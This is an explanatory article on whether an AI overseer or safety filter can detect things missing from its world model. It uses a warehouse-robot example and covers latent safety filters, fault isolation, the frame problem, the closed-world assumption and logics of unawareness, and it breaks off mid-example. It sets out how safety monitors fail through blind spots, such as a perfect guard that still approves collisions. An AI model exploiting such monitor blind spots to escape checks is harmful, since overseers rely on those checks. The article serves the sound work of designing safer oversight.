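# Can an AI Overseer Detect Entities Missing from Its Own Model of the Environment?

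## What it means for something to be missing from an overseer's model

An AI overseer is a system that watches another system, or a physical place, and can raise an alarm, block an action or take over when something goes wrong. Automatic emergency braking in a car is a simple example. A more elaborate overseer checks each movement planned for a robot before the robot makes it. An overseer needs a world model, which is an internal description of what exists around it, what state those things are in and how they change. This model is always much smaller than the world, so it will leave things out, and some of them will matter. Can an overseer detect that something is missing, and if so, can it also identify what?

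*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It defines one as a compressed model of how the state of the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its surroundings and anticipate how they will develop. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers both a hand-written list of objects and a neural network's internal representations.

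A self-driving car illustrates how an overseer depends on its model. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a car whose perception system builds a model of the road and the people on it, while a separate program uses that model to choose manoeuvres. Engineers can add a guard that checks each manoeuvre, build it by traditional methods and verify it thoroughly. But the guard checks a manoeuvre by simulating it against the model, so if a pedestrian is missing from the model, even a guard that works perfectly can approve a manoeuvre that would hit them.

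### A warehouse with three robots

Suppose an overseer tracks three robots and twenty shelves in a warehouse. Its world model has an entry for each robot (position, heading, speed) and each shelf (position). The model also has one rule of motion, which is that a robot commanded to drive at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres every second. Each robot radios its position to the overseer once a second, and the overseer has no other sensor data. Before a robot sets off, the overseer simulates its route in the model and approves the route if it crosses no shelf and no other robot's path.

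Now a contractor brings in a fourth robot of the same make and forgets to register it. That robot is a missing individual. The model has a category for robots and could hold a fourth entry, but it lists only three. The overseer assumes that anything not on the list does not exist (the closed-world assumption), so a route through the fourth robot passes the check.

Next, oil leaks onto the floor of aisle 7. The model has categories for robots and shelves but none for spills, so the spill is a missing kind. Before anyone can add an entry for it, someone has to decide what properties a spill has, how it spreads and what it does to wheels.

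Finally, a new machine next door causes radio interference. Commands arrive garbled, and all three robots slow down because they pause until a clean copy comes through. Interference is a missing variable. The model's list of objects is complete and correct, but its predictions are wrong because its rule of motion makes speed depend only on the command and leaves out signal quality.

Work on household robots makes a similar division. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's model with a true environment that may contain extra objects, extra properties and relations, and extra effects of actions. The robot's system generates guesses to fill the gaps, such as that there is a plate in the second fridge, that the plate is orange, or that pressing a particular button turns on the kitchen light.

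A finer scheme came out of SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, lists the scheme's eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. These levels sort novelties by which part of the world is new. They don't determine what the model lacks, because a new object may need only a new entry or may need a whole new category. Whether anything is missing also depends on how the model was designed. If the warehouse's designers had given every aisle a "floor grip" value, the oil would make an existing value wrong, but nothing would be missing from the model.

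### Uncertainty about a thing, and having no representation of it

Suppose robot 2's radio drops out for eight seconds. The overseer no longer has the robot's exact position, but its model still places the robot within 12 metres of where it last reported. The overseer can refuse every route that enters that circle. Engineers have good tools for this ordinary kind of uncertainty.

The fourth robot has no circle, so widening the circles around robots 1, 2 and 3 makes the overseer more cautious about those three but does not add the fourth to its model. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate the same distinction with an astronomer who models two planets as perfect points. If the real planets are lumpy, the predictions are slightly off, but the astronomer can be aware of this and measure better. Gansch and Adee call this epistemic uncertainty. If there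 is a third planet that the model leaves out, the predictions fail, and measuring the first two better will not fix them. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, while philosophers and economists, who study reasoners more than models, speak of unawareness. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred in practice, and suggest the degree of surprise at new behaviour as a rough guide.

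Learned world models make the problem worse because no designer lists the variables. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The overseer had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, then built a safety filter on each. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed 85% of the time.

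The colour images contained some information about temperature, since melted wax looks different from solid wax. Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images remove about 22% of the uncertainty about whether a moment is safe or unsafe, while infrared images remove about 80%. Plain accuracy would have hidden this gap, because a classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally. A model can therefore score well on average while barely representing the one variable that matters.

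### Detecting that something is missing, and identifying it

When robot 2 takes fifteen seconds over a route that should take ten, the overseer can tell from the times alone that something is wrong. Detecting means telling that something is missing from the model, while identifying means telling what it is. The delay could come from oil, interference or a fourth robot in the way. If robots 1 and 3 are also late in other aisles, a single spill becomes an unlikely cause, but the overseer still can't attribute the delays to interference because its model has no variable for it.

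Engineers who diagnose faults in machines make a similar distinction between detecting a fault and identifying it. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if observations reveal within a bounded number of steps that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if they also reveal which type. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, start with a list of modelled faults. Their method should return the true fault if it is on the list and NULL if it is not, so a NULL result means that a fault has been detected but not identified.

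Ordinary Bayesian updating divides all the probability among the listed faults, so when the true fault is unlisted, it can give a wrong one a probability near 1. To make a NULL result possible, Kong and colleagues add a test before each update. For each listed fault, the test compares the recent prediction errors with those that noise alone would produce, and it rejects the fault if they match poorly. If it rejects every listed fault, the true fault is probably not on the list.

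Even listed faults can be impossible to tell apart. In one of their examples, a machine has two controls, and the fault halves the strength of the second. An operator who uses only the first control will see the same behaviour with and without the fault, no matter how long the operator waits. They propose choosing commands that make the candidates behave differently. In the warehouse, that would mean sending robot 2 down an aisle it does not need to visit, to see whether it slows there as well.

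### The condition for detecting anything at all

An overseer can detect something missing from its model only if that thing changes what the overseer senses and the change violates one of the overseer's expectations.

The oil in aisle 7 meets both once a robot drives into it. Suppose Robot 2 enters the aisle with a command to drive at 1.5 metres per second. Four seconds later, the model predicts that the robot is 6 metres in, but the robot reports by radio that it is only 3.5 metres in. If the usual error is 20 centimetres, a gap of 2.5 metres is easily enough to justify an alarm, even though the model has no category for spills. Bloomfield and Rushby call a large prediction error like this a surprise, and recommend that it trigger slower and more careful processing.

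If the fourth robot is instead switched off and parked in a dead end that no route enters, the three registered robots send exactly the reports they would send if it were not there, so no calculation on those reports can reveal it. If someone later switches it on and it rolls into an aisle, the first sign of it may be a collision.

The interference can also go undetected because its effect is already built into what the overseer expects. Suppose the machine next door was already running when engineers measured the robots' speed and wrote 1.2 metres per second into the rule. Every report would then show the effect and still match the model, so the overseer would raise no alarm until somebody switched the machine off.

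*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) names these failures. A novelty is imperceptible when the world has changed but the observations are no different from past ones, and ignored when the agent does not flag it. The paper's example is a simulated cart that balances a pole. If the simulation also contains a second cart that nobody observes and that never affects the first, any change in the second cart is imperceptible, and failing to detect it does no harm.

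It would be convenient if this held generally, so that whatever leaves no trace also does no harm. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that it does not. Their system has two quantities: x₁, which the overseer's model keeps, and x₂, which it drops. With u as the command, they change as follows:

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂  
dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The system is safe as long as h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂ is not negative, where ℓ is a positive constant. In this example, c is zero, so x₂ never influences x₁, and a is negative, so x₂ grows by itself. The command u is always zero, and x₁ starts at zero. If x₂ also starts at zero, it stays there and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts even slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and h falls without limit. In both cases the overseer records x₁ = 0 and u = 0 at every moment, and its prediction error is exactly zero. Any monitor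 that reads only this record must therefore give the same verdict on the safe run and the unsafe one. In a warehouse, this could happen if a robot's battery slowly overheated while the robot stayed exactly on schedule.

The overseer can recover x₂ only if the constant c is not zero. In that case x₂ affects the motion of x₁, and the overseer can calculate it as (dx₁/dt − u)/c. The estimate becomes less accurate as c gets closer to zero. With c at 0.01, any error in measuring dx₁/dt is a hundred times larger in the estimate of x₂.

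"Senses" also needs a strict reading, because a camera can capture an object that the overseer's model then discards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball moving through a maze that contained one loose block. An encoder compressed the camera images into a short list of numbers, and a safety filter used those numbers to decide whether to allow each push. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116, although the block was plainly visible in every image.

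A filter using a separate encoder, trained only to predict danger from the same input, separated 86% of the pairs. So an overseer can recover information that its own model discarded if another component reads the raw input, but it provably cannot recover what the sensors never captured. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, so the 86% is weak evidence about other systems.

### The evidence and how to read its scores

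Results from logic, probability and learning theory establish the most an overseer could infer. Controlled experiments measure how often image detectors, learned world models and language models detect what they are missing. Crashes, recalls and live monitoring show what deployed systems missed. Design proposals describe how to build an overseer on the assumption that its model is incomplete.

Many of the experiments report two numbers, one of which is AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. Suppose the warehouse overseer gives each moment a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Three moments when something missing was at work (the positive cases) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal moments score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in eleven of the twelve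 possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the alarm threshold the operator sets. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three bad moments but flags one of the four normal ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.6 flags no normal moments but misses one of the bad ones.

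A detector's AUROC varies widely with what has changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance. The best AUROC was 0.999 when the sensors became noisy, 0.697 when the readings were individually normal but arrived late, and 0.636 when the lander's motion changed only while the main engine fired.

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many checks the overseer makes. Three robots that each report once a second produce 10,800 reports an hour. At a false alarm rate of 1% per report, the warehouse staff would get about 108 false alarms an hour.

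## The frame problem and the assumption that what is not listed does not exist

The unregistered fourth robot passed the warehouse check because the overseer treated its list of robots as complete. Designers build programs this way because a program that reasons in formal logic can prove very little about what will happen next without an assumption like this.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. One of their example plans was to look up a person's number in the telephone book and then dial it. The premises were that the caller has a telephone and a book, the book lists the other person, the other person is at home, and dialling the right number reaches anyone who is at home. These premises did not prove that the plan would work, because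 they did not rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that it does neither. They named the general difficulty the frame problem. A logical description of an action must cover everything the action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes.

### How the axioms multiply

Suppose the warehouse model has five properties: each robot's aisle, each shelf's aisle, what each robot is carrying, whether the lights are on and whether the door is open. It also has five actions: driving to an aisle, lifting a shelf, setting a shelf down, switching the lights and moving the door. Each action directly changes one property, so five rules cover the changes. The other 20 pairs of action and property each need a frame axiom, such as "switching the lights leaves every shelf where it was". With 50 actions and 50 properties,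 the designer would write 50 rules about change and 2,450 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, estimate about two axioms for every pair, since a yes-or-no property can stay true or stay false.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing what each action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. That presumption has to give way when an exception turns up. For example, moving a chair normally doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Ordinary logic cannot express such a presumption, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion.

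### One aisle under each remedy

Suppose the overseer must decide whether aisle 9 is clear. Its records place robots 1, 2 and 3 in aisles 2, 4 and 5, and list no shelf in aisle 9, but the unregistered robot is in aisle 9. In ordinary logic, the records imply neither that a robot is in that aisle nor that none is.

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) formulated the closed-world assumption, under which a program takes a basic fact to be false if it cannot prove it. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that flight 103 does not fly from Vancouver to Toulouse. By the same rule, the overseer concludes that robots 1, 2 and 3 are not in aisle 9 if it cannot prove that they are. To rule out a robot that is not named in its records, the overseer also needs the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, which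 *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) called the domain closure assumption. With both assumptions, the overseer can prove that aisle 9 is clear even though the fourth robot is there, and may send robot 2 into a collision with it.

Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain, but he thought most applications warranted it. An airline's timetable more or less does, because the airline decides which of its flights exist. The assumption is harder to justify for a warehouse register, since whoever keeps the register doesn't control what a contractor brings in.

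The assumption can also produce a contradiction when the overseer has only partial knowledge. Suppose a radio signal establishes that there is a robot in aisle 8 or aisle 9. The overseer cannot prove either location on its own, so it concludes that neither aisle has a robot, which contradicts the signal. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose rules never have an either-or conclusion.

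McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), proposed a different rule. It lets a program conjecture that the only things with a property are those that must have it, given the facts. If A is the set of facts and P is the property, the rule has this form:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ is any candidate description that the program wants to try in place of P. In the warehouse, P is "is a robot" and A lists robots 1, 2 and 3 as robots. Let Φ be "is robot 1, 2 or 3". Then:

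- A(Φ) is true, because each listed robot is one of the three.
- Everything that fits Φ is a robot, because A lists all three as robots.
- So everything that is a robot fits Φ, and there is no fourth robot.

From the recorded positions, the program concludes that aisle 9 is clear. If someone registers robot 4, the first step fails and the program withdraws the conclusion. Circumscription also handles the radio signal, because circumscribing the occupied aisles leads to the conclusion that there is a robot in aisle 8 or aisle 9, but not both. Robot 4 is still no easier to detect than before, since the program withdraws nothing until someone registers that robot.

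Reiter's successor state axioms deal with change. Suppose now that aisle 9 really is empty and the records are correct, until a worker pushes shelf 12 by hand from aisle 6 into aisle 9. Brachman and Levesque derive the axioms in stages. For each property F, the designer collects the conditions under which an action makes F true (call them P) and those under which an action makes it false (N). The designer then assumes that these are the only ways F can change. The result is one axiom per property, where s is the situation before action a and do(a, s) is the situation after it:

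F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

For shelf 12, this means that the shelf is in aisle 9 after an action if and only if a robot has just carried it there, or it was already there and no robot has just carried it away. Five such axioms replace the 25 rules about change and its absence, although the designer still needs a rule for when each action is possible. But "a worker pushes a shelf" is not on the list of actions, so the model still implies that shelf 12 is in aisle 6 and aisle 9 is empty. Brachman and Levesque list this among the method's limits, since it allows no hidden actions or unnamed events. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* gives the example of a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. If a fire blackened a white wall, the model would still imply that the wall was white.

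### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, also tried circumscription on the frame problem. A fact persists through an event unless something about that combination of fact and event is abnormal, and circumscription minimizes these abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a simple story with an obvious ending, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Their axioms were that loading a gun makes it loaded, that shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them, and that facts persist unless something is abnormal.

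The intended outcome has one abnormality, which is that the person stops being alive when the shot comes. But the axioms also permit an outcome with a different single abnormality, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait without any cause and the person survives. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both count as minimal. Circumscription proves only what holds in both outcomes, so it can prove only that the person is alive or dead. An overseer deciding whether to block the shot would have no proof that the shot does any harm. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in two other logics designed for default reasoning.

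Yoav Shoham proposed fixing this by preferring outcomes in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which excludes the outcome in which the gun unloads itself. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gives the right answer here, but objected that the answer depends on the preference, which needs its own justification. After several years, they argued, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

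A successor state axiom also gives the right answer. Waiting is not on the axiom's list of actions that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. But this works because the axiom rules out every unlisted cause of unloading, including real ones such as somebody quietly taking out the bullets during the wait.

### Preconditions and side effects

Frame axioms state what an action leaves unchanged. Designers also have to specify the conditions under which an action works, and McCarthy called the difficulty of listing them all the qualification problem. For example, someone crossing a river by rowboat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

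McCarthy considered a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat. Someone trying to solve it proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't exclude one, and later objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy's solution was to write that the boat works unless something prevents it, and then to circumscribe "prevents", so that the program conjectures that there is no obstacle if the known facts don't imply one. He wrote that in a puzzle everyone may assume that only the mentioned objects exist, but that someone at a real river should treat this as a hypothesis. He also rejected giving bridges and sea monsters low probabilities, because people usually settle on the normal reading before considering such possibilities.

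The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. When a robot drives with a shelf on its back, the shelf moves too, so one of the 20 frame axioms counted earlier, that driving leaves every shelf where it was, is false. The successor state axiom for shelf 12 covers this case only because its designer thought of it.

Designers can instead write general constraints and let the program work out the side effects, but minimising change may again fail to single out the intended outcome. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, gives the example of a power plant where water flows if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply work. When an operator turns on the pump, three outcomes involve equally little change: the water flows, the pump has broken, or the power supply has failed. McIlraith reads the constraint in one direction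 only, so that it can cause water to flow but cannot cause a breakdown. This gives the intended answer for constraints that do not form loops. The method also assumes that each property changes only in the ways the designer has listed.

### The philosophers' version, and the claim that the problem is solved

Philosophers took up the frame problem as a question about any thinking creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, traces this reading to Daniel Dennett, who asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its belief about where the cup is and, if there was a spoon in the cup, where the spoon is. But it can't check every belief each time it moves. Jerry Fodor compared the robot's difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop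 thinking. He argued that the robot can't solve it by deciding in advance which beliefs to check, because anything could turn out to be relevant.

Shanahan replies that the technical problem is more or less solved. Logicians can now describe actions concisely and derive the right consequences, even with simultaneous actions and indirect effects. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) credits successor state axioms with solving the representation problem, and treats inference as a separate problem that needs its own method. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original puzzle. Shanahan is right about the technical problem, because a designer who knows every relevant property, and every action that affects it, can write a compact model that avoids the frame problem.

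Another of Fodor's arguments bears more directly on missing entities. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. His point was that the presumption of no change works only with a suitable vocabulary, and the presumption itself provides no way to choose one. McCarthy had noticed that the results of circumscription similarly depend on vocabulary, such as whether the designer describes a stack of blocks with "on", with "above" or with coordinates.

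### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

All these remedies start from a predefined vocabulary. They determine what follows from the listed facts, but do not test whether the vocabulary lacks a relevant property. The warehouse model has no terms for oil or slipperiness, so a program using it cannot mark the spill in aisle 7 as present, absent or unknown. The closed-world assumption therefore does not produce the false conclusion that the floor is dry. The error appears only in the prediction of how far robot 2 will travel.

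McCarthy's "something prevents it" comes closest to a remedy. Suppose the rule is that a robot commanded to drive arrives on time unless something prevents it. If robot 2 arrives late, the overseer can infer that something did. If it can also rule out every listed obstacle, it reaches the equivalent of Kong and colleagues' NULL result by ordinary logic. This works only because the designer added a placeholder for unknown obstacles. Until a robot is late, the overseer, using circumscription, conjectures that the placeholder is empty.

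### The open-world assumption

A designer can also adopt the open-world assumption, under which a program treats anything it cannot prove or disprove from the listed facts as unknown. Reiter compares this with the closed-world assumption on a database of four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). Teacher a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. When asked who does not teach B, the program answers c and d under the closed-world assumption but returns an empty list under the open-world assumption, because the listed facts do not prove that any teacher does not teach B. To get c and d, someone would have to enter the negative facts as well, and there are eight of those compared with four positive ones.

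The open-world assumption prevents the fatal mistake in the warehouse, because the overseer no longer approves the route on the false conclusion that aisle 9 is clear. It answers "unknown" instead, but it gives the same answer for aisle 3 if that aisle is empty and nobody has recorded that it is. The answer is therefore no evidence that a robot is present. An overseer that refused every route it could not prove clear would refuse nearly all of them until cameras or staff supplied the negative facts aisle by aisle. The overseer cannot even answer "unknown" about the oil, because its vocabulary cannot express the question. Logics of unawareness try to describe a reasoner in that position.

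## Whether a reasoner can know that it is unaware of something

An overseer with no term for oil might still know that its vocabulary is incomplete. Economists care about such knowledge because people who write contracts cannot provide for events that never occurred to them. The usual economic model of knowledge cannot represent unawareness, and attempts to fix it clarify what an agent can know about its own gaps.

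### States, events and knowledge

The usual model starts with a set of states, Ω. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. For each state ω, the model specifies P(ω), the set of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true one. The agent knows an event E if E holds in every state it considers possible, so the set of states in which it knows E is:

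K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is a set of states, so it is also an event, and the agent can know or fail to know it. The event ¬K(E) ("not K(E)") is the set of states in which the agent does not know E.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the model with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson. A household's dog would bark at a human intruder, and its cat would howl at an intruding dog. The three states are a human intruder (a), a dog intruder (b) and no intruder (c). Watson knows that the state is a if the dog barks and b if the cat howls. One night both animals are silent. Holmes infers that there was no intruder, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible. If P(s) is the set of states Watson considers possible when the true state is s, then P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c)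 = {a, b, c}.

In state c, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he still considers state a possible, and in state a he would know. By contrast, someone who is merely uncertain, such as a person waiting for a coin to land, knows that they do not know the result. Watson's double ignorance looks like unawareness, and several economists had suggested modelling unawareness this way.

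Dekel and colleagues show the problem by supposing that being unaware of an event means being ignorant at every level: not knowing it, not knowing that one does not know it, and so on. Watson is then unaware of the human intruder only in state c, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is the event {c}. Watson does not know {c} in any state, so in every state he knows that he does not know it. By the same definition, he is therefore aware of {c}. In state c, then, he is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of the human intruder.

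### The impossibility theorem

A better definition of unawareness might avoid this, so Dekel and colleagues did not commit themselves to one. They let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E and required only three axioms:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E.
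- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

All three seem reasonable for the overseer and the oil. For example, the overseer would need the concept of oil to know "I am unaware of oil".

The proof also needs a condition on knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. Under this condition the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as that it is either raining or not raining. Every model built from a P satisfies it, because P(ω) is always a subset of Ω. The proof then takes four steps:

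1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. The right-hand side of step 2 is therefore ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty.

U(E) is therefore empty for every event E, which means that the agent is never unaware of anything.

Dropping necessitation does not help if knowledge is monotonic, meaning that an agent that knows an event also knows everything that event implies. Steps 1 to 3 still hold, so an agent that is unaware of E does not know Ω. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that knew any event would also know Ω. An agent that is unaware of even one event therefore knows nothing. For example, an overseer with no concept of oil could not know where any robot was.

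Dekel and colleagues found a three-state model that violates both conditions and allows an agent to be unaware of something. But they thought it natural to require that an agent aware of a claim also knows trivial truths about it, such as that the claim implies itself. Under that requirement, an agent that is unaware of even one claim is unaware of all claims.

### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

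KU introspection applies only to a specified event. It rules out knowing "I am unaware of oil" but allows knowing "there is something I am unaware of". Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, and unreasonable only that he knows which event it is. In the warehouse terms, he could detect a gap in his own concepts without identifying it. Their notation cannot express this state of mind, because U always takes a particular event.

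Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006), built a logic that can. They started from a 1988 logic by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, in which each agent has a list of the formulas it is aware of in each state. Aᵢφ means that agent i is aware of the formula φ. Xᵢφ means that agent i explicitly knows φ, so φ is on its list and is true in every state it considers possible. Halpern and Rêgo added variables that stand for formulas, which allows them to write:

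Xᵢ(∃x ¬Aᵢx)

The formula Xᵢ(∃x ¬Aᵢx) means that agent i knows there is some formula of which it is unaware. Moving the quantifier to the front gives ∃x Xᵢ(¬Aᵢx), which means that there is a particular formula of which agent i knows it is unaware. This second formula is always false if awareness of a formula requires awareness of every basic claim in it, because an agent cannot be aware of "I am unaware that there is oil in aisle 7" without also being aware of "there is oil in aisle 7".

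The variable x ranges only over formulas that contain no quantifiers. Otherwise, the truth of "every formula is true" would depend on itself.

### Being unsure whether anything is missing

An ordinary overseer would be unsure whether it is unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo's first logic cannot describe such an agent under two standard assumptions. The first is that awareness of the basic claims settles awareness of everything built from them. The second is that agents know what they are aware of, which means that an agent is aware of the same basic claims in every state it considers possible. All the states also share a single language. Suppose that language has three basic claims. If the agent is aware of only two, it is missing one in every state it considers possible, so it knows that it is missing something. If it is aware of all three, it knows that it is missing nothing.

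*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixed this by giving each state its own language. Suppose the overseer is aware of only two claims, r (there is a robot in aisle 9) and s (there is a shelf in aisle 9). It considers two states possible, one whose language contains only r and s, and one whose language also contains a third claim, z. The overseer is aware of the same two claims in both states, but they make up the whole language only in the first. Because the overseer cannot tell which state it is in, it does not know whether it is aware of everything.

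In Halpern and Rêgo's account, an agent can consider a state possible even when the state's language contains a claim z that the agent is unaware of, because z is only a label. The agent does not understand what z refers to, and swapping it for another unfamiliar label would not change what the agent knows. The number of labels does matter, because being unaware of two claims differs from being unaware of one. An overseer could therefore reason about how many things might be missing without any idea what they were.

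### Knowing that someone else is aware of more

Agents often learn about their own gaps from other agents. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and of which the doctor is unaware, but is unlikely to know what they are. In another of their examples, an investor (agent 1) and a broker (agent 2) both know that the NASDAQ share index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. Only the broker is aware that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor knows this much:

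X₁(∃x(A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x))

There is something that the broker is aware of and the investor is not.

Halpern and Rêgo proved that their first logic, which quantifies over formulas, is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is always true. *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2014) avoids undecidability by replacing the quantifiers with two fixed operators. Cᵢ means that agent i is aware of everything (full awareness), and Rᵢⱼ means that agent j is aware of everything agent i is aware of (relative awareness). The investor's knowledge is written as X₁(¬R₂₁). An agent that is unsure whether it is missing anything satisfies ¬XᵢCᵢ ∧ ¬Xᵢ¬Cᵢ.

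This logic is less expressive, but it covers all of Halpern and Rêgo's motivating examples. It is also decidable, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Ågotnes and Alechina also separate what is true in a state from what anyone in that state could be aware of. For example, it was arguably true in the Middle Ages that a hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron, but nobody then could have been aware of it.

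Relative awareness makes a second observer useful to an overseer even before that observer reports anything specific. If the overseer knows that a floor inspector has categories the overseer lacks, it knows that its own list of categories is incomplete.

### Where the theorem can be resisted

These logics avoid the theorem by working with sentences, since an agent can know one sentence and be unaware of another that is true in exactly the same states. Other researchers wanted to keep working with events but disagree about which step of the proof to reject.

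Dekel and colleagues blamed the use of the same states for both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's own. An agent with no concept of oil should not have in mind states that specify whether the floor is oily. They sketched a model with additional "subjective" states, in which a claim about oil would be neither true nor false. Jing Li's 2009 model gives the agent its own subjective state space, which is less detailed than the full one.

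Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper (2006) use a lattice of state spaces, ordered by how much each can express. Schipper's *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (2022) describes and extends the construction. In the warehouse, a rich space might have four states, one for each combination of aisle 9 being clear or occupied and oily or dry. A poorer space has only two states, clear and occupied. A projection maps each rich state to a poorer one by leaving out the oil. When the true state is "clear and oily", the overseer considers only the poorer state "clear" possible. It is unaware of the oil because that state belongs to a space that cannot express anything about oil.

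The proof now fails after step 3. The overseer never knows that it is unaware of the oil, but the event "it does not know this" includes only states in spaces that can express oil. The poor state that the overseer has in mind is not in that event, so the overseer need not know the event, and no contradiction follows.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that ordinary state spaces are adequate for modeling unawareness. Dekel and colleagues impose their axioms at every state, but their arguments support the axioms only at "real" states, which represent situations that the model is meant to describe. Other states only represent what the agent cannot rule out. Since Dekel and colleagues are willing to let the laws of logic fail at these other states, Fritz and Lederman think the axioms about unawareness could just as well fail there instead.

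They support this with a model that has four states, of which only state 1 needs to be real. In state 1 the agent considers all four states possible, and in each of the others it considers only that state possible. The agent's concepts also fail to separate some of the states:

- In state 1, it cannot distinguish 2, 3 and 4 from one another.
- In state 2, it cannot distinguish 3 from 4.
- In state 3, it cannot distinguish 2 from 4.
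- In state 4, it cannot distinguish 2 from 3.

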